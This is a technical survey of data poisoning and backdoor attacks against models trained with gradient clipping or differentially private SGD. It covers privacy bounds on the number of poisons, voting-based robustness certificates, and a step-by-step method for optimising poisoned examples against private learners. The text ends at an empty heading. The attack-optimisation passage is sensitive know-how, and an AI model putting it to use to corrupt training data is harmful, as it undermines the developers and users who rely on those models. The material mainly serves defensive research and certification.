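# Data poisoning attacks against models trained with gradient clipping or differential privacy

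## How poisoning, gradient clipping and private training work

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training set, and the victim then trains the model on that set. Each added or altered example is called a poison, and k is the number of poisons.

Gradient clipping and differentially private training both hinder poisoning attacks, though engineers introduced them for other reasons. Gradient clipping limits how much a model can change in one training step, usually to keep training stable. Differentially private training limits the effect of each example and then adds random noise, so that nobody can tell with much confidence from the finished model whether a particular person's record was in the data. The same protection means that a single poisoned example can hardly change the model. Attackers can usually insert more than one, however,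 and much of the research is about what happens as the number of poisoned examples, k, grows.

### What the attacker wants and controls

Poisoning is practical because training data often comes from strangers. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who leave corrupted files on the web for a crawler to collect, and others who send them directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot.

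The attacker may have any of three goals. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. In an old attack on spam filters, the attacker fills spam messages with words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them starts to classify legitimate mail as spam. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs, such as how a speech recogniser classifies one digit spoken by a particular person. A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In the classic version, the attacker adds a small pattern to the corner of some training images and gives them a false label. The trained model then does well on ordinary images but fails on any image with the pattern. The attacker must also place the trigger in an input after the model is in use. For targeted and backdoor attacks, researchers report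 the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

The attacker controls only the poisoned examples. The victim controls the training code and the starting weights, and draws the batches and the noise. Researchers tend to assume that the attacker nevertheless knows a lot. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, assume an attacker who knows the whole clean training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the values the noise will take. Because the attacker can't know these values, they define the attack as choosing at most k changes to the training data that minimise the expected value of an objective function over all draws of the noise. The objective might be the distance between the trained model and one the attacker would prefer, or the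 model's error on a few inputs to which the attacker has assigned new labels.

### One training step

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The trainer takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights increases the error on those examples fastest. The trainer then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network privately, modifies this procedure. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced its usual form, in which one step runs as follows.

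1. Draw a batch. Each training example enters it with probability q, the sampling rate, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch separately.
3. Replace each g by g·min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of g and C is the clipping norm. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is. A longer one shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
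5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the batch size B.
7. Move the weights θ against the result, scaled by the learning rate η.

In one line:

θ ← θ − (η/B) · [ Σ g·min(1, C/‖g‖) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

The third operation, per-example clipping, is needed because a single gradient has no natural upper limit. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) points out that scaling the inputs down, say from pixel values of 0 to 255 to values between 0 and 1, does not create a limit, since the millions of weights in a deep network can still produce an enormous gradient in the worst case. Per-example clipping is slow because it needs a separate gradient for each example, while standard software computes the gradient of a whole batch at once. In *How to DP-fy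 ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) call computing these separate gradients the slowest part of DP-SGD.

Papers define the noise differently, so their values of σ may not be directly comparable. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, and Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, use the form above, adding the noise to the sum before dividing. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), the printed algorithm adds noise of standard deviation σC after averaging. Taken literally, that is B times as much noise, so with a batch of 250, their σ = 1 would be σ = 250 here. They ran an existing software library, so the difference is probably only in the printed algorithm. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) also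 adds the noise after averaging, and it includes the clipping norm in σ.

The same confusion has caused errors in real code. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) found that the implementation of Backpropagation Clipping, a private training method, understated the possible effect of one example by a factor of the batch size, so the method did not provide the privacy its designers had claimed. Below, σ always means the standard deviation of the noise added to the sum, divided by C.

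### The step worked by hand

Suppose the clipping norm C is 1 and the model has only two weights. Three clean examples have the gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Each has length 1, so clipping doesn't change them, and they add up to (2.6, 0). The attacker adds one poisoned example with the gradient (−50, 0), which is fifty times the clipping norm and points in the opposite direction to that sum. The table gives the first coordinate of the averaged gradient before any noise is added, and the second coordinate is always zero. In the last column, the trainer averages the gradients first and then clips the average to length C.

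| Batch | No clipping | Per-example clipping | Whole-batch clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clean | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 clean, 1 poison | −11.85 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| 3 clean, 3 poisons | −24.57 | −0.07 | −1.00 |

Without clipping, the poison moves the average from 0.87 to −11.85, and the model takes a large step in the attacker's direction. Per-example clipping shrinks the poison's gradient by a factor of fifty, to (−1, 0), but doesn't change its direction. The average then falls only to 0.40, so the model still moves the right way. However, the attacker can add more poisons. Three in the batch are enough to reverse the step, and fifty are needed to get back the full push of 50.

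Clipping also doesn't stop clean gradients from shrinking as the model learns the clean examples. If the three clean gradients above were a tenth as long, they would add up to 0.26, and one poisoned gradient clipped to −1 would outweigh them. A smaller C doesn't necessarily help. With C = 0.1 and the original gradients, the clipped clean gradients add up to 0.26 and the poisoned one is −0.1, the same proportion as before. Once every gradient in the batch is longer than C, lowering C further only makes the whole step smaller, including the noise.

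Clipping shrinks any gradient larger than the threshold C, whether it comes from an honest example or a poisoned one. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) gives the example of three one-dimensional gradients, 4, −1 and −1, with C = 1. Their true mean is 2/3 and their clipped mean is −1/3, so clipping reverses the step even without an attacker.

Private training then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. With σ = 1, the noise added to the sum of 1.6 from three clean examples and one clipped poison has standard deviation 1. About one time in eighteen, it is large enough to reverse the step. Over many steps the noise partly cancels, while the effect of a poison that always pushes in the same direction accumulates. Pradhan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one example has a gradient of length C in a fixed direction and all other gradients are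 zero. If the trainer draws that example m times in T steps, the total has mean mC and standard deviation σC√T.

With T = 10,000 training steps, a sampling rate of q = 0.01 and a noise multiplier of σ = 4, the trainer draws a single poisoned example about 100 times. If C is the clipping norm, the example's total push is 100C, which is hard to notice because it is only a quarter of the noise's standard deviation of 400C. Ten identical examples push 1,000C, or two and a half standard deviations. A real poisoned example should have less effect, because its gradient changes direction as the model changes and shrinks once the model has learned the example.

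### Clipping the whole batch

Large models are usually trained with a different kind of gradient clipping from the one in DP-SGD. Abadi and colleagues note that clipping was already popular for reasons unrelated to privacy, and that clipping after averaging is usually enough for those purposes. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) gives both formulas. Ordinary clipping rescales the gradient of the whole batch, while DP-SGD rescales each example's gradient before summing them.

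The difference is large for poisoning because whole-batch clipping limits the length of the step but not one example's share of it. In the table, a single poison changes the average from 0.87 to −1.00, so the clipped step is short but points entirely in the direction the attacker wants. A report that a model was trained "with gradient clipping" is therefore no evidence that the model resists poisoning unless the report also states what was clipped.

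Under per-example clipping, adding one example changes the gradient sum by at most C. Under whole-batch clipping, *DataGuard* (2026) and *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* both note that adding one example can reverse a result of length C, a change of 2C. Noise can cover a change of 2C, so clipping whole groups is compatible with privacy. *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) divides the data into fixed small sets, clips the average gradient of each set, sums the results and adds noise. It proves that this method has the same privacy guarantee as per-example clipping. However, a poisoned example with a huge gradient can still dominate its set's contribution.

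### Differential privacy

Per-example clipping carries no formal privacy guarantee by itself, as Jagielski and colleagues stress. A changed example still changes the weights in a definite way, and someone who knew everything else about the training could detect it. The guarantee comes from clipping and noise together. In words, differential privacy means that changing one example changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. In symbols, a randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

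Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues advise a δ far below one divided by the number of training examples, and report that practitioners in deep learning usually accept an ε of up to 10. The trainer computes ε from σ, q and the number of steps. C does not affect ε, because the noise is proportional to C. For the example above (σ = 4, q = 0.01, 10,000 steps) with δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues obtain ε ≈ 1.26.

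To apply the definition to poisoning, let D′ be the clean data, D the same data with one poison added, and S the set of models that make the mistake the attacker wants. Suppose training on clean data produces such a model 1% of the time. At ε = 1, the poison can raise that to at most about 2.7%. At ε = 5, the formula permits anything up to 100%, so an ε that is considered respectable in deep learning may rule out very little even when k is 1. For larger k, the definition implies only a weaker guarantee, called group privacy.

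"Neighbouring" has two common meanings. Abadi and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if one contains a single example that the other lacks (add/remove). Jagielski and colleagues call them neighbours if replacing one example in the first produces the second (replace-one). Replacing an example can change the sum of clipped gradients by up to 2C, because it can swap a gradient of length C for its exact opposite, while adding an example changes the sum by at most C.

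Pradhan and colleagues give a general conversion, by which a procedure that is (ε, δ)-private under add/remove is private under replace-one with 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ. An ε of 2 becomes 4, and δ grows about eightfold. Computing the replace-one guarantee directly for DP-SGD gives a tighter bound. Most software libraries compute ε under add/remove, which is appropriate for an attacker who adds poisoned examples but gives too low an ε for one who alters existing examples.

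The two meanings also differ in how they affect the division by the batch size. Adding an example makes the dataset larger, which raises the expected batch size. If the trainer divides by that number, the noise in the update becomes very slightly narrower, and an observer can measure its width from many samples if the model has many weights. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual analysis ignores this. They tested four implementations, mostly on small datasets, and measured more leakage in a single step than the usual guarantee allows. The effect depends on a divisor that varies with the data. If the trainer fixes the divisor in advance, the division only rescales the output, and differential privacy still holds after any processing that doesn't use the data again.

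### Older methods that add noise once

Before DP-SGD became the standard, private learning mostly used simpler models and drew noise only once. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, analyse two such methods for classifiers like logistic regression. In output perturbation, the trainer fits the model as usual, then adds noise to the finished weights. In objective perturbation, the trainer adds a random linear term to the loss function, then finds the weights that minimise this modified loss. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that objective perturbation generally gave a more accurate classifier at the same level of privacy.

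The analysis of both methods assumes that every input has length at most 1 and that the slope of the loss is at most 1. These assumptions already bound each example's gradient, so neither method clips gradients. The analysis also requires a convex loss and a strongly convex regulariser (the penalty on large weights). Under these conditions, replacing one of n examples moves the best-fitting weights by at most 2/(nΛ), where Λ is the strength of the regulariser. For example, the bound is 0.02 with 10,000 examples and Λ = 0.01. Output perturbation scales its noise to this bound.

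Deep networks do not meet the conditions that output and objective perturbation require, such as convexity, so adding noise to gradients became the dominant method. Ma and colleagues designed their attacks against output and objective perturbation, so the first results on poisoning private learners come from small convex models trained with one draw of noise and no clipping.

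## What can be proved about the number of poisons

Before building any attacks, Ma and colleagues proved a limit on what any attack can achieve with k poisons. Their proof uses only the definition of differential privacy, so it covers DP-SGD as well as the older methods that add noise once. It assumes nothing about the attacker's skill, so the limit holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing power.

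### The basic bound

The attacker's objective gives each possible trained model a score, and the attacker wants to lower J, the average score over the random draws of training. Suppose that the score is never negative and that training satisfies pure ε-privacy, where δ is zero. Then for any threshold a, the probability that the score exceeds a on the clean data is at most e^ε times the same probability after one poison. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve that plots its probability of exceeding a against a. Since the bound holds at every point on the curve, it also holds for the area, and so J(clean) ≤ e^ε · J(one poison).

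A training set with k poisons is k single changes away from the clean set. Each change can divide J by at most e^ε, which gives

J(k poisons) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean).

The attacker therefore needs at least (1/ε)·ln τ poisons, rounded up, to divide the average cost by τ. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 poisons, and dividing it by 100 takes at least 47. No number of poisons can reduce a positive average cost to zero.

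Often the attacker just wants the model to make a particular mistake, and the quantity of interest is the probability p of that mistake. Ma and colleagues handle such goals with a second version of the theorem, for costs that are zero or negative. Let the cost be −1 if the model makes the mistake and 0 if it doesn't, so that J equals −p. The same argument then gives

p(k poisons) ≤ e^(kε) · p(clean).

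The table shows the fewest poisons that could raise the probability of a mistake from 1%.

| ε | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column is ln 50 divided by ε, rounded up. The last column also depends on a second limit, because differential privacy keeps the probability of avoiding the mistake from shrinking by more than a factor of e^ε per poison. This limit is stricter once the mistake is more likely than not. Applying the stricter limit at each poison gives 79 poisons at ε = 0.1, whereas the formula above would give only 46. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) proved in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that applying the limits one change at a time gives the best bound that holds for every procedure with the same guarantee.

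The minimum number of poisons depends on the starting probability and on the definition of "neighbouring". If training on clean data produces the mistake 10% of the time, then at ε = 0.1 the minimum for reaching 50% falls from 40 poisons to 17. If the trainer computed ε under add/remove, altering one example counts as two changes, so 40 changes are only 20 altered examples.

### What δ does to the bound

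DP-SGD has a positive δ, and this weakens the bound. Each poison can now multiply the probability of the mistake by e^ε and then add δ. Later poisons multiply the δ that earlier ones added, so after k poisons

p(k poisons) ≤ e^(kε) · p(clean) + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Ma and colleagues have to assume that a general cost has an upper limit, because δ leaves a small probability unconstrained by the definition. If the cost were unlimited, even a tiny probability could change the average cost by any amount.

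The next table shows the δ term for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The last column uses the usual textbook form of group privacy, in which a procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one example is (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ)-private for k examples.

| k | Factor e^(kε) | δ term, step by step | δ term, textbook form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.017 | 0.24 |
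| 10 | 22,026 | 0.13 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 162,755 | 0.95 | 19.5 |

Once the δ term exceeds 1, the formula no longer limits the probability, which is always at most 1. The step-by-step version reaches that point at 13 poisons.

For a mistake that starts at 1%, the δ term hardly matters, and the minimum for reaching 50% stays at 4 poisons when ε = 1. It matters for mistakes that clean training practically never produces, such as an odd response to a trigger that doesn't occur in the clean data. Under pure ε-privacy, an outcome with probability zero keeps probability zero however many poisons the attacker adds, but a positive δ removes this protection. With δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, the stricter of the two limits, applied at each poison as before, allows 13 poisons to raise the probability of such an outcome from zero to about 91%, and 23 to make it certain. Ma and colleagues similarly note that with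 a positive δ, a finite number of poisons may reduce the average cost to zero.

### A tighter rule for Gaussian noise

A single pair of ε and δ only roughly describes the privacy that Gaussian noise provides. Dong and colleagues describe it with one number, μ. Training is μ-Gaussian private if detecting a change to one example is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. They consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically not private.

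Under this definition, k changes turn μ into kμ. Each poison can move the bell curve by at most μ, and k poisons can move it by at most k times as far. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), which applies the idea to business records, writes the rule as a limit on the probability of any outcome:

Φ⁻¹(p(k poisons)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p(clean)) + kμ.

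Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. A probability of 1% is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, 50% is at the mean, and 99% is 2.33 standard deviations above it. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% therefore takes at least 2.33/μ poisons, and raising it from 1% to 99% takes at least twice as many.

In the earlier example of a training run with σ = 4, q = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, one poison's total push was a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, so μ is about 0.25. By the rule, getting from 1% to 50% then takes at least 10 poisons. The ε of 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues obtained for the same run gives a minimum of only 4. Part of the difference comes from their accounting, since an exact conversion of μ = 0.25 at the same δ gives ε ≈ 0.93, which raises the minimum to 5. The rest comes from using a single pair of ε and δ instead of the whole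 curve.

DP-SGD's guarantee is only approximately Gaussian, because a poison is in some batches and not in others. Dong and colleagues prove that the guarantee approaches the Gaussian form when a training run combines many steps that each reveal little. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) avoids the approximation. Each of the k poisons enters a batch with probability q, so the number in a batch follows a binomial distribution. With k = 10 and q = 0.01, about 90.4% of batches contain no poison, 9.1% contain one and 0.4% contain more. In a batch, j poisons can shift the sum of the clipped gradients by at most jC, and the noise has standard deviation σC. In the worst case, the output of a step with poisons therefore follows a mixture of bell curves centred on 0, C, 2C and so on, weighted by these probabilities, while the output of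 a step without them follows a single bell curve centred on 0. A computer can combine this comparison over all steps. With batches of a fixed size, each poison also replaces a clean example, so Ganesh's bound counts it twice.

Ganesh tested this on a common setting for the image dataset CIFAR-10, with 2,000 steps, q = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001. The ε for a group of k examples grew almost in proportion to k, even when it was around 50, whereas the ε from the textbook rule grew exponentially. At σ = 1, TensorFlow Privacy, a standard library that relied on the textbook rule, returned an infinite ε for any group of nine or more, because the rule needs a single-example δ too small for the software to handle. This infinite ε is a numerical error, so it isn't evidence that nine poisons can have an unlimited effect.

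Ganesh's calculation is exact for someone who sees the model after every step. An attacker who cares only about the finished model's mistakes might face a stricter limit. Ganesh conjectures that the difference between the two limits is small or zero for networks like those used in deep learning, but nobody has proved this.

### Why these are only minimum counts

All these inequalities give only lower bounds on the number of poisons. An attacker with fewer than the minimum can't succeed at the stated rate, but having more doesn't guarantee success. The entry of 1 for ε = 8 means that the theorem gives almost no protection there, although one poison may not be enough.

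Real attacks should need more poisons than the minimum because the bound has to hold for every training set, including the extreme case described earlier, in which the clean gradients are all zero and the poisons always push at full length in one direction. Real training is less favourable to the attacker. The bound also covers every possible outcome, while an attacker wants one particular mistake and has to find examples that cause it. Ma and colleagues found a gap between the theorem and the results of their own attacks, and concluded that private learning seems to protect substantially better in practice than in theory. The gap could also mean that the attacks were weak, so it doesn't show how many poisons the best attack would need.

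The minimum is much smaller than the number of poisons that experiments often allow. One poison per thousand examples, for instance, is 50 poisons in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. To guarantee that an attacker needs at least 50 to get from 1% to 50%, the trainer would need a pure ε of about 0.08, or a μ of about 0.047. Deep networks rarely get close to that ε without losing most of their accuracy. For attacks of this size, a proof based on the usual ε rules out almost nothing, so any protection has to come from something other than the theorem.

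### Certificates by voting

The bounds so far limit a probability over many training runs, so they don't show whether a particular prediction is safe. A certificate is a proof that up to a stated number of poisons cannot change a given prediction. The usual way to get one is to train many models and take a vote among their predictions.

The simplest scheme, Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), uses neither clipping nor noise. The trainer splits the training set into N disjoint parts and trains one model on each, and the models vote on each prediction. A fixed function of each example determines which part it goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. Adding or removing an example therefore affects only one part and changes at most one vote. Suppose 80 of 100 models vote for "cat" and 13 for "dog". After 33 additions, the worst possible count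 is 47 to 46 and the prediction is still "cat", so the certificate is 33. Altering an example can count as two changes, since the altered version may land in a different part.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference arises because the scheme needs many models, each trained on a small part of the data. Each change can close the gap between the two leading classes by two votes, so N models can't certify against more than about N/2 changes. Certifying against 500 changes on MNIST takes at least 1,000 models, each trained on 60 images or fewer. Models can learn to recognize handwritten digits from that few images, but models trained on tiny parts of CIFAR-10 often disagree. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) refined the scheme in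 *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, raising the share of certified test images by up to 3.05% on MNIST and 3.87% on CIFAR-10, with the same accuracy on clean data.

Certificates from DP-SGD also use votes, but every model trains on the whole dataset or a large sample of it, so a poison can reach every model but can change the vote shares only slightly. The trainer runs DP-SGD many times on the same data, with fresh batches and noise, and counts how often each class wins for a given input. The certificate is the largest number of changes to the data that cannot lower the probability of a vote for the leading class to that of its nearest rival. This is the calculation from 1% to 50% run backwards. With μ = 0.25 and only two classes, a prediction that 99% of runs agree on cannot be changed by any 9 changes to the data, and one that 90%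 agree on cannot be changed by any 5.

The certificate applies to the vote. A developer who trains and deploys one private model gets only the limit on probabilities, because that model may be one of the few that make the mistake.

### The 2023 certificates and their error

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) applied this method to DP-SGD in *Enhancing the Antidote*. They certified each test image separately, whereas Ma and colleagues had bounded an average cost. They trained 1,000 small networks on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format. On CIFAR-10 they trained 500, each on 10,000 of the images. They then calculated a lower bound on the leading class's true share, at 99.9% confidence, and searched for the largest number of changes it could withstand.

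Liu and colleagues report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the vote both classifies correctly and certifies against at least a stated number of changes. On Fashion-MNIST with σ = 3, their best variant reached 52.21% at 80 additions or removals. The best of the earlier methods, which included Deep Partition Aggregation on the same network design, reached 27.23%. More noise gave larger certificates but lower accuracy on clean data. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes certified more changes for high-confidence predictions but fewer for moderate-confidence ones.

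These figures depend on a theorem that is wrong as stated. Liu and colleagues analysed DP-SGD directly to avoid the loose textbook group-privacy rule. With r poisons in the training set, a batch contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r. Their theorem substitutes this probability for q but leaves the noise level unchanged. This assumes that all the poisons in a batch can together shift the gradient sum by at most C, when two can shift it by 2C. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies the error and proves a corrected theorem, in which the noise multiplier becomes σ/r.

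The correction is safe but pessimistic, since it treats any batch with a poison in it as if it held all r of them. The error was probably small at the radius Liu and colleagues emphasise. With batches of 128 from 60,000 images and 80 added poisons, about 14.4% of batches contain one poison and 1.3% contain two or more. The flawed theorem bounds the average push per step at 0.157C, about 8% below the correct bound of 0.171C. At 500 poisons the bounds would be 0.66C and 1.07C, a much larger gap. Liu and colleagues haven't proved the 52.21% figure, though a correct proof may well give something close to it.

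### The 2026 method

The 2026 paper also replaces the flawed theorem with a much tighter calculation for an attacker who can make R additions and removals in total. The calculation uses the same binomial mixtures as Ganesh's.

1. Split the R changes into every possible combination of additions and removals. There are R + 1 of them, from R additions and no removals to the reverse.
2. For each combination, write down the worst case for one training step. The removed examples give the clean run a binomial mixture of bell curves on one side of zero, and the added ones give the poisoned run a mixture on the other side.
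3. Combine the steps numerically. The result is the smallest valid δ for every value of ε, a curve called the privacy profile.
4. Use the profile to calculate the lowest share to which the leading class can fall and the highest share to which its nearest rival can rise.
5. Certify the prediction if the leading class stays ahead in all R + 1 cases.

In the fourth step, any point on the profile gives a valid lower limit on the probability that a class wins on the poisoned data. If the class wins with probability p₁ on the clean data, this limit is e^(−ε)·(p₁ − δ(ε)). The method picks the ε that makes the limit highest. Liu and colleagues used Rényi differential privacy, a less precise summary of the same information, and lost some of the protection in converting it.

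Splitting the changes into separate cases helps because different combinations have the worst δ at different values of ε. A single profile for "any 100 changes" would take the worst δ at each ε and so describe an attack stronger than any real combination. With separate cases, the certificate is the best that can be proved from the vote shares and DP-SGD settings alone, treating the network as a black box.

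The experiments fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, with σ = 3, C = 1 and batches of 128. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the new accounting gave higher certified accuracy than Rényi accounting. The paper also compares DP-SGD with Deep Partition Aggregation, which used 100 parts for CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 for MNIST.

The settings show roughly how large these certificates can be. Eight passes over CIFAR-10 take 3,125 steps with q = 0.00256, for which the Gaussian approximation gives a μ just under 0.05. The table compares the resulting certificates with those from 100 parts, assuming that all votes go to two classes.

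| Share of votes for the leading class | DP-SGD, σ = 3 | Deep Partition Aggregation, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 5 changes | about 10 |
| 90% | about 26 | about 40 |
| 99% | about 48 | about 49 |

For the same vote share, partitioning certifies at least as many changes as DP-SGD, except when predictions are nearly unanimous, where DP-SGD certifies more. In practice the vote shares will differ, because each partitioned model for CIFAR-10 learns from 500 images, while a DP-SGD model learns from all 50,000 but with clipping and noise. Which method certifies more images depends on whether the smaller training set or the clipping and noise does more harm, and starting from a network already trained on other images reduces both effects. With either method, these certificates cover at most about 50 changes, or 0.1% of the training set.

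The number of models also limits what can be certified. Even if every run votes for the same class, a finite number of runs can't prove that the true share is 100%. At 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous runs give a lower bound of 93.3% on that share, enough to certify about 30 changes in this setting. A thousand runs raise the bound to 99.3% and certify about 50 changes, and ten thousand certify only about 65. Each run is a full private training, and each prediction afterwards needs every model's vote. The 2026 paper lists this computational burden first among its limitations, and notes that the work can run in parallel and in advance. Deep Partition Aggregation takes far less computation to train, because its N models together pass over the data only once per epoch, like a single ordinary model. Its certificates also hold with certainty, while those from DP-SGD hold with a stated confidence.

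In exchange, DP-SGD certificates combine easily with other kinds of noise, and the 2026 method uses this to cover backdoors, where the attacker changes the training set and also adds a trigger to the test image. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the test image before the models vote, computes a privacy profile for that noise, and combines it with the profile for training. The certificate holds for any R additions or removals together with any trigger up to a certain size, measured by the length of the difference between the clean and triggered images. This covers faint triggers spread over the image, but a bright patch in one corner can easily exceed the limit.

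A further variant covers an attacker who can alter R training images only slightly. If the trainer also adds noise to the images, the noise sometimes hides the alteration completely. When the alteration is half as long as the noise's standard deviation, the δ at each ε falls to about a fifth of its value for an unlimited change to the same R images.

### Private and robust estimation

Statisticians have stronger protection for simpler problems, such as estimating a mean. A robust estimator of the mean stays accurate when a fixed fraction of the data is corrupt, so the number of poisons it tolerates grows with the dataset, whereas group privacy at a given ε protects against a fixed number.

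Robustness and differential privacy are close enough that researchers can often build one from the other. Dwork and Lei used robust statistics as a starting point for private estimators in 2009. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives a general conversion that treats the robust estimator as a black box. For many problems, including estimating means and covariances, the resulting private estimators have the best possible trade-off among accuracy, privacy and the amount of data. For Gaussian data, the paper also gives versions that run in a practical amount of time and tolerate nearly the largest possible fraction of corrupt data.

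Robustness alone isn't enough for such a conversion. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. First, privacy has to hold for every dataset, while a robust estimator's guarantee holds only if the clean data follow a suitable distribution. Second, a robust estimator only has to resist outliers, while a private estimator's output must also change very little when an ordinary data point changes.

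Georgiev and Hopkins proved a theorem in the opposite direction, from privacy to robustness. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses it to show that some private estimates are hard to compute. The theorem's basic idea follows from the bound at the start of this section. If an ε-private estimator fails with probability β on clean data, then k poisons can raise that probability to at most e^(kε)·β. The estimator is therefore reliable as long as k is well below ln(1/β)/ε. To tolerate 100 poisons among 10,000 data points at ε = 1, it needs a failure probability on clean data below e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. Estimators of a mean can have failure probabilities that small, because their errors become exponentially rarer as the number of data points grows.

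By contrast, the probability that a neural network gets one particular image wrong may be 1% or 10% across training runs, and more data of the same kind need not make it vanish. The conversions also assume that the clean data are independent draws from a distribution of a known type and that the goal is to estimate a few of its parameters. Images or text collected from the web don't meet these assumptions, so for deep networks the only provable numbers of poisons are still those from group privacy and from votes.

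## Attacks optimised against a known training procedure

The theorems give a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, while a working attack gives an upper bound for the learner it targets. Ma and colleagues built what they believe were the first poisoning attacks aimed at private learners. They attacked logistic regression and ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), trained with older private methods that add noise once rather than with DP-SGD.

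### Searching for poisons when training is random

Ma and colleagues' attacker picks k existing training examples to alter, then uses stochastic gradient descent to lower the average cost J by adjusting those examples instead of the model's weights. The attacker usually takes 5,000 descent steps.

1. Draw a noise value b from the distribution the victim will use.
2. Train the private learner on the current poisoned data with that b, to get the weights θ.
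3. Calculate how the cost would change if each poison moved slightly.
4. Move each poison in the direction that lowers the cost.
5. If a poison's feature vector is now longer than 1, scale it back to length 1. In regression, also keep its label between −1 and 1.

The rescaling is there because private learners assume bounded inputs, and an example outside the bounds would be easy to spot.

Calculating the effect of each poison by retraining would be slow. Ma and colleagues avoid it by using the fact that a trained convex model sits at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. For logistic regression with objective perturbation, this condition is

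λθ − Σ yⱼxⱼ / (1 + exp(yⱼ θ·xⱼ)) + b = 0,

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the features and label (+1 or −1) of example j, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. When a poison moves, the left-hand side must remain zero, so θ has to shift by a compensating amount. Differentiating the condition gives that amount without any retraining.

For example, suppose a model with a single weight is trained on 21 points evenly spaced between −1 and 1, labelled by their sign, with λ = 10 and a noise value b that leaves the weight at zero. Moving one point by 0.1 changes the weight by about 0.004, and changing b by 0.1 changes it by about 0.008. One poisoned point has little effect on such a model, so the attacker needs many that shift the weight in the same direction.

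The result for a single noise value may be far from the average, but the errors cancel over many draws. Ma and colleagues prove this for their learners.

The attacker also has to decide which k examples to alter. In shallow selection, as Ma and colleagues call it, the attacker picks the k examples for which a small initial movement would change the attacker's objective most. In deep selection, the attacker first solves a relaxed problem in which every example may move, with a small penalty on the squared distance, and then keeps the k examples that moved furthest. Deep selection can find examples that affect the objective substantially only after they have moved far.

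Finally, the attacker can simplify the problem by setting the noise b to zero throughout and optimising against the ordinary learner. Ma and colleagues tried both kinds of selection with and without noise, and always tested the poisons on the private learner. Deep selection with noise was generally the most effective. Optimising without noise can still work on larger models. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* that examples optimised against ordinary SGD remained useful for auditing DP-SGD.

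### Results on small private models

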